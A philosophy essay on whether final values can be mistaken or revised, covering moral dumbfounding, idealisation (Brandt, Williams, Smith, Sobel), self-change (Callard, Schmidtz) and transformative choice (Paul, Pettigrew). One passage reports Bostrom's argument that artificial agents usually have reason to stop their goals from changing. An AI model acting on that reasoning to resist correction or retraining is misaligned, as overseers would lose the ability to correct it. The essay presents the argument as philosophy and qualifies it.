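Moral verdicts can survive arguments in a similar way. In an unpublished study from 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed 30 students about several odd stories. In the most famous one, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday, decide to have sex. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again and keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. Most of the students said this was wrong. When they mentioned the risk of deformed children, the interviewer reminded them about the contraception. When they mentioned emotional harm, he pointed out that there hadn't been any. Many ran out of reasons but stuck to their verdict, and some said they couldn't explain it. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding.

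Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015) doubted that the students had run out of reasons. In their studies, people tended not to believe that what Julie and Mark did was harmless, whatever the story said. A reader may think that the siblings took a risk and were lucky, and taking a risk can be wrong even when nobody is hurt, as with driving home drunk. The researchers could also manoeuvre people into saying that they had no reasons, but people took this back when given the chance. Once the researchers set aside everyone who believed that the act was harmful or that it broke a moral norm, the number of dumbfounded people was not significantly different from zero.

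Cillian McHugh and colleagues have tried to measure the effect more carefully. In interviews they reported in 2017, participants admitted to having no reasons in 17% of cases and merely declared the act wrong in another 9%. When participants used a computer and could choose the answer that the act was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, 20% of a college sample and 16% of an online sample chose it. When they could instead answer that the act was wrong without admitting that they lacked a reason, many more did so.

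McHugh and colleagues replied to Royzman in 2020 that someone who ticks a box saying the siblings might have been harmed has not shown that this is why she condemns them. She might have agreed with any respectable reason, just as people in the choice blindness experiments readily explained choices they had never made. So McHugh and colleagues credited people with a harm-based reason only if they had also mentioned it unprompted or applied it consistently to other cases. Few people met this standard, and some dumbfounding remained. The standard is probably fair, though a person can have a reason without thinking to mention it.

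### No support, or none needed?

If some people really are dumbfounded, one could say that their verdict has lost its support. They thought incest was wrong because it hurts people, and they have conceded that this case hurts nobody, so they should withdraw the verdict or at least be less sure of it. On this reading, they are like a man who still feels afraid of a dog after learning that it is friendly.

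One could also say that the students' objections to incest never needed any support. A woman who wants her headache to stop doesn't owe anyone a further reason, and perhaps some people object to incest in itself, in the same way. If so, the interviewer is wrong to ask for a deeper reason and to treat their silence as a failure. The students would then have brought up deformed children to try to give him the kind of answer he seemed to want.

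Evidence could help to decide between these readings in a particular case. If a woman condemns Julie and Mark as firmly after the interview as before, and is content to say that what they did is simply wrong, her objection looks basic. The participants who chose that option on McHugh's computer may have been like her. If she is disconcerted to find that she has no reasons, it seems that she expected to have some and thought her verdict rested on them. Many of Haidt's students did seem puzzled by themselves, but even such puzzlement isn't decisive. Hubin's tap-turner once turned taps only to get a drink, and now does it for its own sake. An objection to incest could likewise begin as a fear of harm and persist without that fear, and a person who hadn't noticed the change would be surprised to find that her old reasons no longer supported it.

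Showing that an objection is basic doesn't show that it is sound. An objectivist about reasons can agree that the woman needs no further argument and still think she is objecting to something harmless. A Humean will say she is making no mistake, unless the objection conflicts with other things she cares about, such as leaving people alone when they do no harm.

A verdict about Julie and Mark is also a judgement about other people's behaviour, and a person can judge an act wrong without caring much whether anyone does it. Another of Haidt's tasks comes closer to what people want for themselves. The interviewer offered students $2 to sign a paper selling him their soul. The paper stated that it was not a binding contract, and they could tear it up afterwards. Most refused, including some who didn't believe in souls, and they had trouble saying why. If a student only wants to avoid losing sleep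 over signing, he can ask himself whether he really would. But if he wants never to have signed such a thing, the fact that the contract isn't binding gives him no reason to take the money.

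## Would fuller information or reflection show a final value to be mistaken?

The students who refused to sell their souls had heard the interviewer's case and still didn't want to sign, but a critic could say that they hadn't thought about it for long enough. Many philosophers have proposed a roughly similar test of final values, which asks whether a person would keep a value if she were better informed or more reflective. This test, which they call idealisation, takes its standard from the person herself, as Gilboa's does. The grass counter can ask why he should care about military usefulness, but it would be odd for him not to care what he himself would want if he knew more.

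In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart. She doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. She may want the marriage for its own sake, but the marriage she imagines is different from the one she would have.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt tests desires by a procedure he calls cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly represents the relevant facts to herself, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive this procedure or be produced by it, and irrational if the procedure would remove it. Hubin gives the example of the desire to have children, which would be irrational in someone who would lose it by picturing dirty nappies, sleepless nights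 and endless squabbles often enough.

Brandt expected the procedure to remove desires with certain histories. A man who was poor as a child may crave more money when he already has more than he can spend, and a woman bitten once by a bad-tempered dog may want to avoid all dogs. Neither need believe anything false. The man knows his bank balance, but the knowledge hasn't affected what he wants, and Brandt thought that dwelling on it might. This lets Brandt explain how a desire could be at fault when no belief is. He also wanted the procedure to use only facts, so it can't include telling the man that greed is bad.

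Brandt then distinguishes two ways an action can be rational. It is rational "to a first approximation" if the person would do it with her present desires and the best beliefs available to her. It is fully rational if she would do it with those beliefs and with desires that had all passed the test. A desire that fails the test therefore does not help make an action fully rational. Hubin doubts that anyone needs to care about being fully rational in this sense.

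### The diner who loses his taste for tripe

Hubin imagines a diner who wants tripe for dinner but, being squeamish, would stop wanting it if he repeatedly pictured where tripe comes from. His desire fails Brandt's test, yet he seems to have no less reason to order tripe. Similarly, you might stop wanting to spend your life with someone if you learned every thought that person has ever had, but this is no reason to leave if you will never learn them. Brandt could hope that the facts would remove the diner's squeamishness instead of his appetite, but Hubin sees no reason to expect it.

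Brandt counts a fact as relevant to a desire only if it affects that desire because of its content and wouldn't affect every other desire in the same way. Hubin replies that thinking vividly about Nazi atrocities might take away his desire for dinner while strengthening his desire to oppose fascism. The atrocities would then count as relevant, and Brandt's account would make it irrational to want dinner. The order in which a person considers the facts might also determine which desires she keeps. So much vivid thinking might even upset her brain chemistry and leave her unable to want anything, which wouldn't show whether her earlier desires were rational.

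In another of Hubin's cases, an investor wants to buy shares in a company that is about to crash. Her desire would also disappear if she knew the facts, and she ought not to act on it. Hubin says this is because she wants to make money and the shares will lose it, not because the desire would disappear. Given the facts, the investor *should* lose her desire, whereas the diner merely *would*, and Hubin thinks that only the former counts against a desire.

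We can easily say what "should" means for the investor, because we can check her desire against the further desire it serves, but a final value serves no further desire. Suppose a vegetarian says the diner lost his appetite because he finally noticed what is wrong with eating tripe, and Hubin says he was only squeamish. They agree about what the diner would feel and about every fact he would be picturing. To settle whether his desire should have survived, they would need a standard for what is worth wanting, and Brandt designed his test to work without one.

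Brandt's best reply is that most people have reason to care about the test's results anyway. Desires that conflict with what they know make them uncomfortable and tend to make them less happy. He concedes that this argument doesn't work "if you are uninterested in happiness or avoiding dissonance". Hubin accepts all this, since it makes the test matter only because of other things people want. The rich man may be pleased to learn that his craving would fade, because he would like to retire. The diner has no such motive, so he can order the tripe even after learning that he would fail the test.

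### Williams on gin and petrol

In *Internal and External Reasons* (reprinted in 1981), Bernard Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Williams says the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, though he thinks he does. On Williams's view, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation that starts from his present motives and corrects his false beliefs could lead him to do it. These motives include loyalties, projects and emotional habits as well as desires.

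The man was mistaken about what was in the bottle, but not in wanting gin. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, suspects that cases like this make idealisation look more powerful than it is. Once we know what someone wants, it is easy to tell him how to get it. It is much harder to work out what someone with conflicting desires should ultimately want.

Williams thinks deliberation can change what a person wants for its own sake. Besides looking for means, people consider how to combine their projects, which of them matter most, and what would count as an entertaining evening. Imagination can also give them new desires or remove old ones. A man who has always dreamed of living alone on a remote island might picture a wet February there, hour by hour, and find that he no longer wants to live there.

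But Williams insists that deliberation has to begin with something the person already cares about. His example is Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family urge him to become a soldier like his ancestors. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing else he cares about would lead him to enlist. Williams thinks that if Owen's family still insisted he had a reason to enlist, they would be saying something false or just trying to bully him.

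This view also implies that a man who is cruel to his wife has no reason to treat her better if none of his motives could lead him to do so. Williams accepts this. He says we can still call the man cruel, selfish and brutal, and that we add nothing by telling him he has a reason he can't see.

Christine Korsgaard pointed out in 1986 that Williams's condition doesn't rule out any reasons until we know which kinds of deliberation are sound. If some line of reasoning could bring everyone to see that cruelty is worth avoiding, then the husband has a reason to be kind by Williams's own standard. Williams would reasonably ask to see that reasoning, since no known argument has convinced everyone. But an argument can be sound even if some people are unmoved by it, as the Tortoise was by *modus ponens*.

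### Would fully rational people agree?

Michael Smith thinks such reasoning exists. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he holds that a person has reason to do whatever she would want herself to do in her situation if she were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and has made her desires as coherent and unified as she can. Smith adds that all fully rational people would agree about what to do in any situation, whatever they wanted to begin with. If they didn't, a person's reasons would depend on which desires she happened to start with, and he thinks something so arbitrary couldn't justify anything.

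On Smith's view, fully rational people can enjoy different things. If you like wine and your friend likes beer, you can agree that a wine lover should go to the wine bar and a beer lover to the pub, because your tastes are part of your situations. So the grass counter would need everybody else to agree that someone who enjoys nothing else should count grass, but they wouldn't have to count it themselves.

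Agreement on this scale would give critics a standard that nobody could dismiss as belonging only to other people. Smith uses it against a successful criminal who believes that he has a reason to get rich however much he harms others. Almost everyone disagrees with the criminal, and Smith considers it arrogant of him to ignore this evidence about what fully rational people would want. Smith also thinks that moral argument has led people to agree on questions that once divided them, such as slavery, and that this gives us some reason to expect agreement on others.

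Such agreement could have other explanations. People have similar bodies and needs, they learn from one another, and the winners of wars impose their laws on the losers. Street's coherent eccentrics, who are well informed and consistent but want different things from the rest of us, look like counterexamples to Smith's claim that fully rational people would converge in their desires. Smith could reply that we have only a sketch of these people and that a full description would reveal some incoherence. It might, but he would have to find the incoherence without assuming that their unusual desires are unreasonable.

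Smith accepts that his claim might be false, in which case he thinks nobody has any reason to do anything. The grass counter would have no reason to count, and his neighbours would have no reason to watch football or go to the dentist. Anyone who uses Smith's view to criticise the grass counter is therefore relying on a prediction about what everyone would want after ideal reflection. If that prediction is wrong, the critic has no reason to pursue their own values either.

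### The problem of the first kisses

These tests assume that a person could be well informed about the lives she might lead. Sobel, Connie Rosati and others doubt that anyone could have an accurate impression of all those lives. In Sobel's example, a woman could have had her first kiss with any of many people, and to compare these kisses she would need to know what each would have been like. But after she has experienced several, she can no longer find out what another would be like for someone who had never kissed anyone.

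Sobel considered in 1994 the proposal that she forget each kiss before the next. At the end she would have to remember them all at once to compare them. It is hard to predict how anyone would react to that, and unclear why her reaction then should count for more than the one she had to each kiss at the time. Rosati argued in 1995 that character causes similar trouble. A woman might need a contemplative temperament to appreciate a nun's life from the inside, and that temperament would prevent her from appreciating a gambler's. If she had each temperament in turn, we would have to decide which one she should have when comparing the lives. A being who could appreciate every possible life would be very unlike her, and she might wonder why its preferences should matter to her.

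Despite these difficulties, Sobel finds accounts based on informed desires the most plausible ones we have of what is good for a person. Some versions also require less information. Williams asks only that the person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis asks that she imagine her options accurately. A critic of a single value needs even less information. To show that the islander would give up his dream by the end of February, the critic doesn't need to know how he would like being a jockey.

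Giving up a value after learning or imagining more is enough to show that it rested on ignorance, but keeping it doesn't show that it would survive further information. A man who still wants to live alone on an island after imagining February there might change his mind if he learned something else about the island, or about the people he would leave behind.

### Why trust a better-informed self?

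Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, thinks that if things are good for us because we want them, it is hard to explain why we should consult the desires we would have if we were better informed, rather than the ones we have. He compares this to replacing the weak battery in a watch. Replacing it makes sense because there is a correct time and the watch may be wrong. If the time simply were whatever your watch showed, you would have no such reason to replace the battery. Similarly, if things are good for us because we want them, there is no independent fact about what is good for us that our desires could fail to match.

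If these philosophers relied on people's actual desires, they would have to say that the unhappy marriage is good for the woman because she wants it. They can avoid this result by appealing to what she would want if she knew more, but Enoch thinks that they can't explain why informed desires matter. The natural explanation is that informed people are better at recognising what is worth wanting, but only objectivists about reasons can say this.

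Sobel replies with the example of someone trying to find out which flavour of ice cream she likes best. She might rinse her mouth between samples, vary their order, and make sure that she is equally hungry for each. Even if there is no flavour that she *ought* to like best, these precautions are sensible because they ensure that she is responding to the ice cream itself. In the same way, Sobel says, we correct a person's picture of her options because a desire based on a false picture isn't really for the option as it is. The facts she needs to get right are about what the marriage would be like, not about whether it would be good.

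Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. One weakness in the ice cream example, which Sobel credits to a referee, is that the taster presumably wants to enjoy herself from the start. The precautions, like the information that the bottle contains petrol, then only help someone get what they already want.

Hubin later argued, similarly, that when people are disappointed to get what they had wanted, their disappointment is a sign that they never wanted it for its own sake. If so, the woman's final value wasn't mistaken. She wanted something else, perhaps companionship, and wrongly believed she would get it from this man. Sobel would say that she did want the marriage for its own sake, but only as she falsely imagined it. It is hard to see what evidence could decide between these descriptions, and either way she would be wise to call off the wedding.

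Sobel's reply to Enoch seems to justify correcting people's pictures of what they want, but Brandt's procedure does more than that. The diner already knows exactly what tripe is like to eat. When he broods on its origin until he can't face it, he isn't finding out that he had wanted something different. The reply also doesn't explain why a person's desires have to be unified, as Smith requires, if she already sees clearly what each of them is for.

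### Many better-informed selves

Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. If you care about other people and learn that the novel would change you too, you might call it brainwashing, even though you would say after reading it that it had opened your eyes. If your better-informed self has read everything, she has read this novel, so it isn't obvious that you should listen to her about what to value.

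The order of events may matter as well. A man who meets a woman who loves the Stoics may move to another state with her, start reading Seneca and make friends with libertarians, and end up with values he would never have had if he had met someone else first. A person probably has many possible better-informed selves who want different things, and someone who consults them has to know which of them has authority. Carlsmith considers several ways of choosing:

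- **By a procedure that is best for everyone.** The obvious candidate is to give people full information. But if the facts you know now can't tell you what to want for its own sake, it is unclear how knowing the rest would help.
- **By the procedure the person herself favours.** She may be torn between several. She may also favour one that would protect her present prejudices from anything she might learn.
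- **By the procedure she would favour if she were idealised.** This is like telling a group that can't agree on how to vote to choose a method by using the best method of voting. It also excludes very little, since the new egoist is delighted to have read the novel.

A defender can reply that these selves may agree about a lot. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his own better-informed selves would devote themselves to eating as many bricks as possible. If almost all of a person's better-informed selves would reject some value, she has good grounds for doubting it, even if nobody can say exactly which of them has authority, just as we can call someone bald without knowing exactly where baldness begins.

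Carlsmith accepts this, but he thinks each of us still has to decide how far to defer to such selves. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith believes the friend could simply reject that self and its values. But if the friend may ignore an idealised Voldemort, it seems the grass counter may also ignore an idealised version of himself who has taken up tennis.

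### Testing the grass counter

The grass counter probably knows more about counting grass than anyone else, so he is unlikely to have false beliefs about it. His friends could still ask him to dwell on a few facts. Each of his totals will soon be out of date, because grass grows and gardeners mow it. Nobody will read his notebooks, and if he lives to be eighty, he has about thirty summers left.

He might stop counting because the totals go out of date so quickly, which would suggest that he wanted a lasting record and hadn't noticed that he wasn't getting one. But if he stopped because his friends had made him think too much about worms, they would have put him off counting without showing him any mistake, as happened to the diner with the tripe.

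The best argument that a man is mistaken to devote his life to counting blades of grass is that he may not know what he is missing. If he has never had a close friend, a few months of company could show him what friendship is like and change what he wants. He would have good reason to try it if he cares at all about how his life goes. But Rawls supposes that the man by nature enjoys nothing except counting grass. He might try friendship, understand it as well as he could, and go back to counting.

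Brandt would then have to say that the man's desire to count is rational. Williams would have to say that the man has a reason to count, and no reason to join his friends' walking club unless it would serve something else he cares about. Smith could still say that the man is making a mistake, but only if fully rational people would agree that someone who enjoys only counting should do something else.

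Shemmer (2013), in *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination*, discusses the view of some Humeans that a final desire gives a person a reason to act only if it is fully informed and he endorses it. Following Bratman, Shemmer takes endorsing a desire to mean having a policy of treating it as a reason, in practice as well as in theory, that doesn't conflict with one's other such policies. The grass counter's desire could meet all these conditions.

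If the man's desire to count gives him a reason to count, Shemmer argues, it also gives him a reason to keep wanting to. If he had no reason to keep the desire, it would be rational for him to wish it away if he could, and his reason to count would go with it. But it isn't normally rational to get rid of a reason just by wishing. So Humeans must either deny that desires give people reasons or accept that such desires also give people reasons to keep them.

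Parfit finds the second option absurd, because it implies that someone with a fully informed desire to be in pain later would have a reason to keep wanting the pain. Shemmer answers that most people wouldn't endorse such a desire, since they have a policy of disregarding passing wishes that would make them suffer. He thinks Parfit's intuition reflects what is true of most people, so it is weak evidence about a rare person who did endorse the desire.

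Even if Shemmer is right, the grass counter's reason to keep his desire comes from the desire itself. If he had spent his life pressing flowers and endorsed that just as firmly, he would have had an equally good reason to keep wanting to do that. So he could have this reason whether or not the number of blades of grass in a park is worth finding out, which is what his friends wanted to know.

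## By what standards can people revise their own final goals?

The grass counter's friends would like him to want something else, and people sometimes wish this for themselves. They choose a vocation before they care much about it, or try to love music that bores them. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) describes Bill, who has never been a fan of classical music but decides to try to appreciate it. He takes a music appreciation class, listens to one piece every night before bed and buys a season ticket to the symphony. He doesn't expect the music to relax him or help him impress anyone, and it takes time and money away from things he already cares about. Suppose he now spends his evenings coaching a children's football team, which he loves for its own sake, and can't properly pursue both coaching and music.

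If Bill learns to love music, he will probably coach less and not mind. This looks like a loss by his current values, but in five years, with different values, he may think it was the best thing he ever did.

### Why not keep the goals one has?

Bostrom argues that an agent normally has a reason to stop its final goals from changing:

1. An agent decides what to do by the final goals it has now.
2. It is more likely to promote those goals in the future if it still has them then.
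3. So, judged by its present goals, a change in them will usually make things worse.
4. So it usually has a reason to prevent the change.

Bostrom applies this argument, which covers only final goals, mainly to artificial agents. He thinks preserving their goals could matter more to them than preserving themselves, since a program that can copy itself doesn't need any particular copy to survive.

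Bostrom allows several exceptions, in which an agent may have reason to change its final goals. An agent that nobody trusts may get better deals if it comes to value promise-keeping for its own sake and lets others verify this. An agent may also change its goals to please or frustrate others who care what it values. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming someone motivated by compassion. And if part of its goals takes up a lot of memory and will rarely affect its decisions, it may do better to delete that part.

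He also notices that people often let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. Some people change them knowingly. For example, a woman who doesn't particularly like children now may decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. She may already want to be someone who cares about another person in that way, or she may want to be a parent and accept that the love comes with it.

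The argument is stronger for some final values than for others. Bill would refuse a pill that made him stop caring whether his own children were safe, because he wants them to be safe whether or not he goes on caring. But if he plays squash for fun, he needn't worry that he might be bored with it in ten years, because he wants to play then only if he still feels like it. Parfit called such desires conditional on their own persistence, and losing one frustrates no desire. Bill's love of coaching probably involves both kinds of desire. He wants the children he coaches to have a good coach, which somebody else could be, and he wants to spend his evenings coaching for as long as he enjoys it.

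### Was the goal ever terminal?

Miles compares changing a terminal goal to taking a pill that would make you want to murder your children. He says people almost never want to do such a thing, except in some bizarre edge cases. He adds that if you rationally want to do something that changes one of your goals, that goal wasn't terminal.

This doesn't follow from the argument for preserving goals. Suppose Bill has two final values, coaching and his marriage, and sees that his passion for coaching is ruining the marriage. He might sensibly try to care less about coaching. He would be giving up one value for the sake of another, but that doesn't mean he had coached for the sake of his marriage. Similarly, Bostrom's forgetful agent deletes a goal to save memory, even though the goal was not a means to saving memory.

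Miles could define a terminal goal as one that its holder could never rationally want to change. Then no example could refute him, but we would no longer learn anything from his claim about the things people want for their own sake. We also couldn't call Bill's love of coaching terminal until we had checked that no possible conflict would make him give it up, and very few human values would pass that test.

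Some people on internet forums argue that an ideally rational agent has perfectly consistent values and so never has grounds to change one. If it seems to change a value, it must be acting on a different one. Others reply that human beings aren't ideal agents, that their values are unsettled, and that they do change them. One commenter adds that even an ideal agent might agree to change its values as part of a bargain with a powerful rival. Another thinks we should first find out whether there are objective moral truths and fall back on our own values only if there aren't any.

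One post describes a science fiction story about a man who is sexually attracted to children. The authorities watch him so closely that he can never act on the attraction, and doctors could easily remove it, but he keeps it because he considers it part of who he is. The post raises the questions of why we can imagine him being tempted to have it removed, and whether that temptation would be irrational. It's hard to see why it would be. He may want to stop being a danger to anyone, and that gives him a reason to lose the attraction even if it was never a means to anything.

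So a person with several final values can revise one by the standard of the others. But this only helps her choose among the values she already has, and Bill is trying to acquire a new one.

### Working out what one wants

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we deliberate about what promotes our ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor deliberates about how to heal people, not about whether to. The Greek phrase that translators sometimes render as "means" is broader than that word and can also cover the things that an end consists in, so the passage may not support the common reading that reasoning can only find means.

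In the twentieth century, Aurel Kolnai and David Wiggins argued that much of our deliberation is about what our ends consist of. Suppose that Bill wants his evenings to be well spent. He has to work out what a well-spent evening is before he can look for an efficient way to have one. If he concludes that it would include listening to music, then music is part of what makes the evening good rather than a tool for producing a good evening, and he can want it for its own sake.

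*Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (Richardson 1994) develops this into a theory of how we can settle our final goals rationally. Roughly, we make an end more specific by adding detail about how, when, where or with whom to pursue it, so that anyone who achieves the more specific end also achieves the original one. We then see how well the result fits with our other ends and revise whichever seems least worth keeping. Bill might first decide that an evening is well spent if he is useful to somebody. After a few years he may notice that he dreads the school holidays, when nobody needs him, and conclude that his idea of a well-spent evening left something out.

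In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) doubts that this applies to final ends. Someone who wants aerobic exercise can deliberate about whether to run two miles or use a stationary bicycle. He can compare what each would do to his knees, how long each would take, and whether the bicycle would wake the neighbours, all without asking whether to exercise.

Schmidtz is right about exercise, which is a fairly definite aim. But "a well-spent evening" is so vague that Bill has hardly any standard for comparing football with music until he decides something about what he wants. In deciding, he does more than carry out an aim he already had. Still, he never asks whether evenings are worth spending well, and his original aim excludes so little that the grass counter could honestly conclude that a well-spent evening is one spent counting grass.

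### Something to live for

Schmidtz begins his own account with Kate, a teenager who badly wants to do something with her life but has no idea what. She decides to become a surgeon, and years later she pursues surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her original aim of choosing a career a "maieutic end", from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by giving birth to another end.

Bill could be in Kate's position. Suppose his football team disbands and his evenings are empty. He wants something to care about, chooses music, and two years later listens to a string quartet because of what he hears in it. Schmidtz argues that the reason for *choosing* an end can differ from the reason for *pursuing* it, so Bill can choose music to fill his evenings without listening to it for that reason. Schmidtz may have cultivated his own love of writing partly because it would help him get a university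 job, but this doesn't mean that he will lose interest in writing when he retires.

If Kate had become a surgeon only for the prestige and then stopped wanting prestige, she would have no reason to carry on. But once she has settled on a career, she no longer needs the aim of settling on one, and she can drop it without making surgery pointless. Schmidtz compares this to chasing a parked car that has started to roll down a hill. The owner values the car all along, but he only has to chase it until he catches it.

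Schmidtz also suggests that a person's ends could justify one another in a circle. Choosing final ends, such as a career, a spouse or a cause, gives us something to live for. That strengthens our will to survive, and surviving lets us keep pursuing those ends. A person has to start somewhere, perhaps with a bare instinct to survive, but Schmidtz compares that instinct to the launching pad a rocket leaves behind, not to the foundations of a house. If this works, it answers the argument that justification must stop at an end that nothing supports.

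Whether the circle works depends on what we want it to justify. It gives Kate a reason to have final ends, and a reason to choose surgery if surgery would absorb her, but it would also support any other end that absorbed her as much. Schmidtz accepts this limit, saying he means to show how final ends can be rational "as choices, not as ends per se".

He does think we can compare the ends we might adopt by how much they would give us to live for. This depends partly on how important a pursuit feels. Ending world hunger matters more than coaching children's football, but a person who feels useful on the pitch and overwhelmed by famine may have more to live for as a coach. It also depends on whether the pursuit is hard enough. People who build model ships would lose interest if a ship took only a moment to assemble. The pursuit should also suit the person's abilities. Kate loves playing jazz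 guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it will never give her the sense of competence she gets from medicine.

Schmidtz can use these comparisons to criticise some people who are perfectly satisfied. A chess grandmaster may find chess supremely important because he has lost the ability to find anything else important. He has something to live for, but perhaps less than he could have had, and if he tires of chess he will have nothing. Someone who wants above all to be high on drugs will become less able to pursue goals and less inclined to care about them. Schmidtz is cautious about judging the grandmaster, and mentions the mathematician Paul Erdős, who had no job, family or home, yet lived to 83 and published about 1,500 papers.

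The grass counter passes this test if, as Rawls supposes, he could never have enjoyed anything else, because counting grass then gives him more to live for than any other pursuit would.

Schmidtz doesn't offer a procedure for choosing ends. If Bill can't decide between music and carpentry, he may have to pick one and hope to grow into it. Schmidtz thinks this is no stranger than choosing a car when several would do equally well. At some point, dithering any longer is worse than choosing any of them.

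### Learning to value something

In Callard's example, Bill takes up music because he suspects that it has a value he can't yet appreciate. She doubts that he is just trying to fill his evenings, since he already has plenty to do. She calls pursuing a value in this way aspiration, and contrasts it with self-cultivation, in which a person changes herself to suit values she already has. Callard was a vegetarian when she visited relatives in Hungary, and she came to think that refusing their food made her a bad guest. She started to eat meat, and tried to enjoy it, because she already valued hospitality, so unlike Bill she could see in advance exactly what she would gain.

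Callard, like other philosophers, thinks that valuing music involves more than believing it's good. A person who values music also responds to it emotionally, treats it as giving him reasons to act, and regards these responses as appropriate. Bill believes that music is good, or something like it, but the slow movement still sends him to sleep. Callard therefore thinks it sounds hollow when he says he is going to the symphony for the sake of the music.

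This limits what people can achieve by checking their values for consistency. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) supposes that someone has exactly three values and wants to assess the first. If he uses all three to assess it, he assumes the answer. If he asks whether a person with only the other two should adopt the first, the result doesn't apply to him, because he has all three. He can still notice that one of his values fits badly with the rest, or that he ought to have another. But concluding that he ought to value something doesn't make him value it. Bill, for example, has concluded that he ought to value music, but he still doesn't value it when he goes to concerts.

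She then sets out a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If Bill's new value follows from his old ones, he was already committed to it, so he hasn't acquired a new value. If it doesn't follow from them, his old values gave him no reason to acquire it, and the change just happened to him. Callard's solution is to give authority to the later values, so that Bill's efforts succeed or fail by the standards of the music lover he is trying to become, not those of the man he is now. This is a claim about which standard applies, not a claim that the future causes anything in the present. In the same way, a beginner's translation of Homer is wrong by the standards of people who know Greek.

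Bill therefore acts on what Callard calls a proleptic reason. One side of it appeals to him as he is now. Perhaps he likes his teacher, or looks forward to the chocolate he allows himself at the interval. The other side is the value of music, which he will see clearly only later. He keeps trying to improve his present reasons because he knows they aren't quite the right ones. Callard concludes in *Proleptic Reasons* that such reasons don't fit Williams's view that a person must be able to reach his reasons by sound deliberation from his present motives.

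Critics doubt that Bill needs a new kind of reason. The review *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* objects that Callard's learners have no actual desire to engage in their pursuits, only an intellectual respect for them. Most people who take up music have enjoyed some of it and want more. Even a man who had never enjoyed any might reason that his friends have good judgement, that they love the symphony, and that he wants good things in his life. Williams could accept both of these explanations for taking up music.

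Callard expects this reply, and answers with the example of college students. They go to college partly to find out what is worth wanting, so they aren't like informed shoppers, but they also aren't like small children, whose teachers decide what is good for them. She thinks there must be something in between, and that seems right. It's less clear that students in this position have an unfamiliar kind of reason. They may have an ordinary one, such as trust in their teachers, together with a poor grasp of what their teachers are trying to show them.

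Finding a standard for revising goals faces a more serious difficulty. With enough practice, Bill could also come to love slot machines, and by his new standards he would approve of every hour he had spent on them. Callard says she is assuming that the changes she discusses are for the better. On that assumption, Bill is learning something. To defend it, we would have to say that music is more worth valuing than slot machines, which is what Hubin wants critics to explain.

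### Choices that change the chooser

L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises the problem in the language of decision theory. According to Friedman's *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (2015), Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can transform a person. It transforms her epistemically if it teaches her something she couldn't have learned without that kind of experience, and personally if it changes her point of view enough to alter her core preferences. Paul's main example is having a first child, which she thinks does both.

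Normally a person can decide by imagining how each option would turn out and judging how much she would like it. If an experience is epistemically transformative, she can't imagine it well enough to do this. Bill doesn't know what it would be like to hear a late Beethoven quartet as someone who loves it does. The personal change creates a separate problem. Even if a reliable friend could tell Bill exactly how he would feel, he might rate the options differently by his present values than by his later ones.

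If he consults his later self, who will have experienced both football and music, he is consulting someone the choice itself has produced. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) notes that many parents, once they have a child, prefer to have had that very child. They might have approved just as sincerely of a life without children. Pettigrew discusses the same problem for nudges, which arrange a choice to steer people towards one option. If a nudge changes someone's values, that person may later call it legitimate only because of the change.

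Edna Ullmann-Margalit concluded in 2006 that such a choice "straddles two discontinuous personalities with two different rationality bases", and that reason can't determine which of them should prevail. Paul is less pessimistic. Rushton, in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, quotes her as saying that people can sometimes decide rationally to have a child, though not by imagining what having their child would be like and rating that experience. She suggests they could instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

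Callard objects that this gives a person the same reason to have a child as to emigrate, since she would discover something either way. *Choosing to be changed* adds that it leaves out who the person already takes herself to be, as well as her moral reasons. If Bill asks only whether he is curious what it's like to love music, he ignores that he is a coach and that 12 children are expecting him on Thursday.

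### Weighing present and later selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew proposes that we treat a person as a group. He says in *Choosing for Changing Selves I* that he wrote the book after trying for a long time to decide whether to adopt a child. He came to think of himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. He proposes that the collective should choose by a weighted average of what its members want.

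Suppose that Bill's present values give football 8 and music 3, while the values he would have as a music lover give football 4 and music 6. Let *w* be the weight he gives to his present values, so that his later ones get 1 − *w*. I leave out his past values to keep the example simple. The averages are:

- football: 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 4*w*
- music: 3*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 − 3*w*

Football scores higher than music if 4 + 4*w* is greater than 6 − 3*w*, which means that *w*, the weight Bill gives his present values, must be more than 2/7, or about 0.29. If he gives his present and later values equal weight, football scores 6 and music scores 4.5. If he gives his present values a weight of only 0.1, because he will live with the later ones for so much longer, music scores 5.7 and football scores 4.4.

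The result now depends on *w*, and it isn't clear what could determine that weight. Bill's present self would presumably favour a high weight for his present values, and his later self a low one. If he averages their opinions about the weight, he needs another weight. Pettigrew devotes the second part of his book to arguments about the weights, including how much our past selves should count, for example when someone makes a decision on his deathbed. But a person who cares only about what he values now could refuse to average at all, and the formula doesn't show that he would be mistaken.

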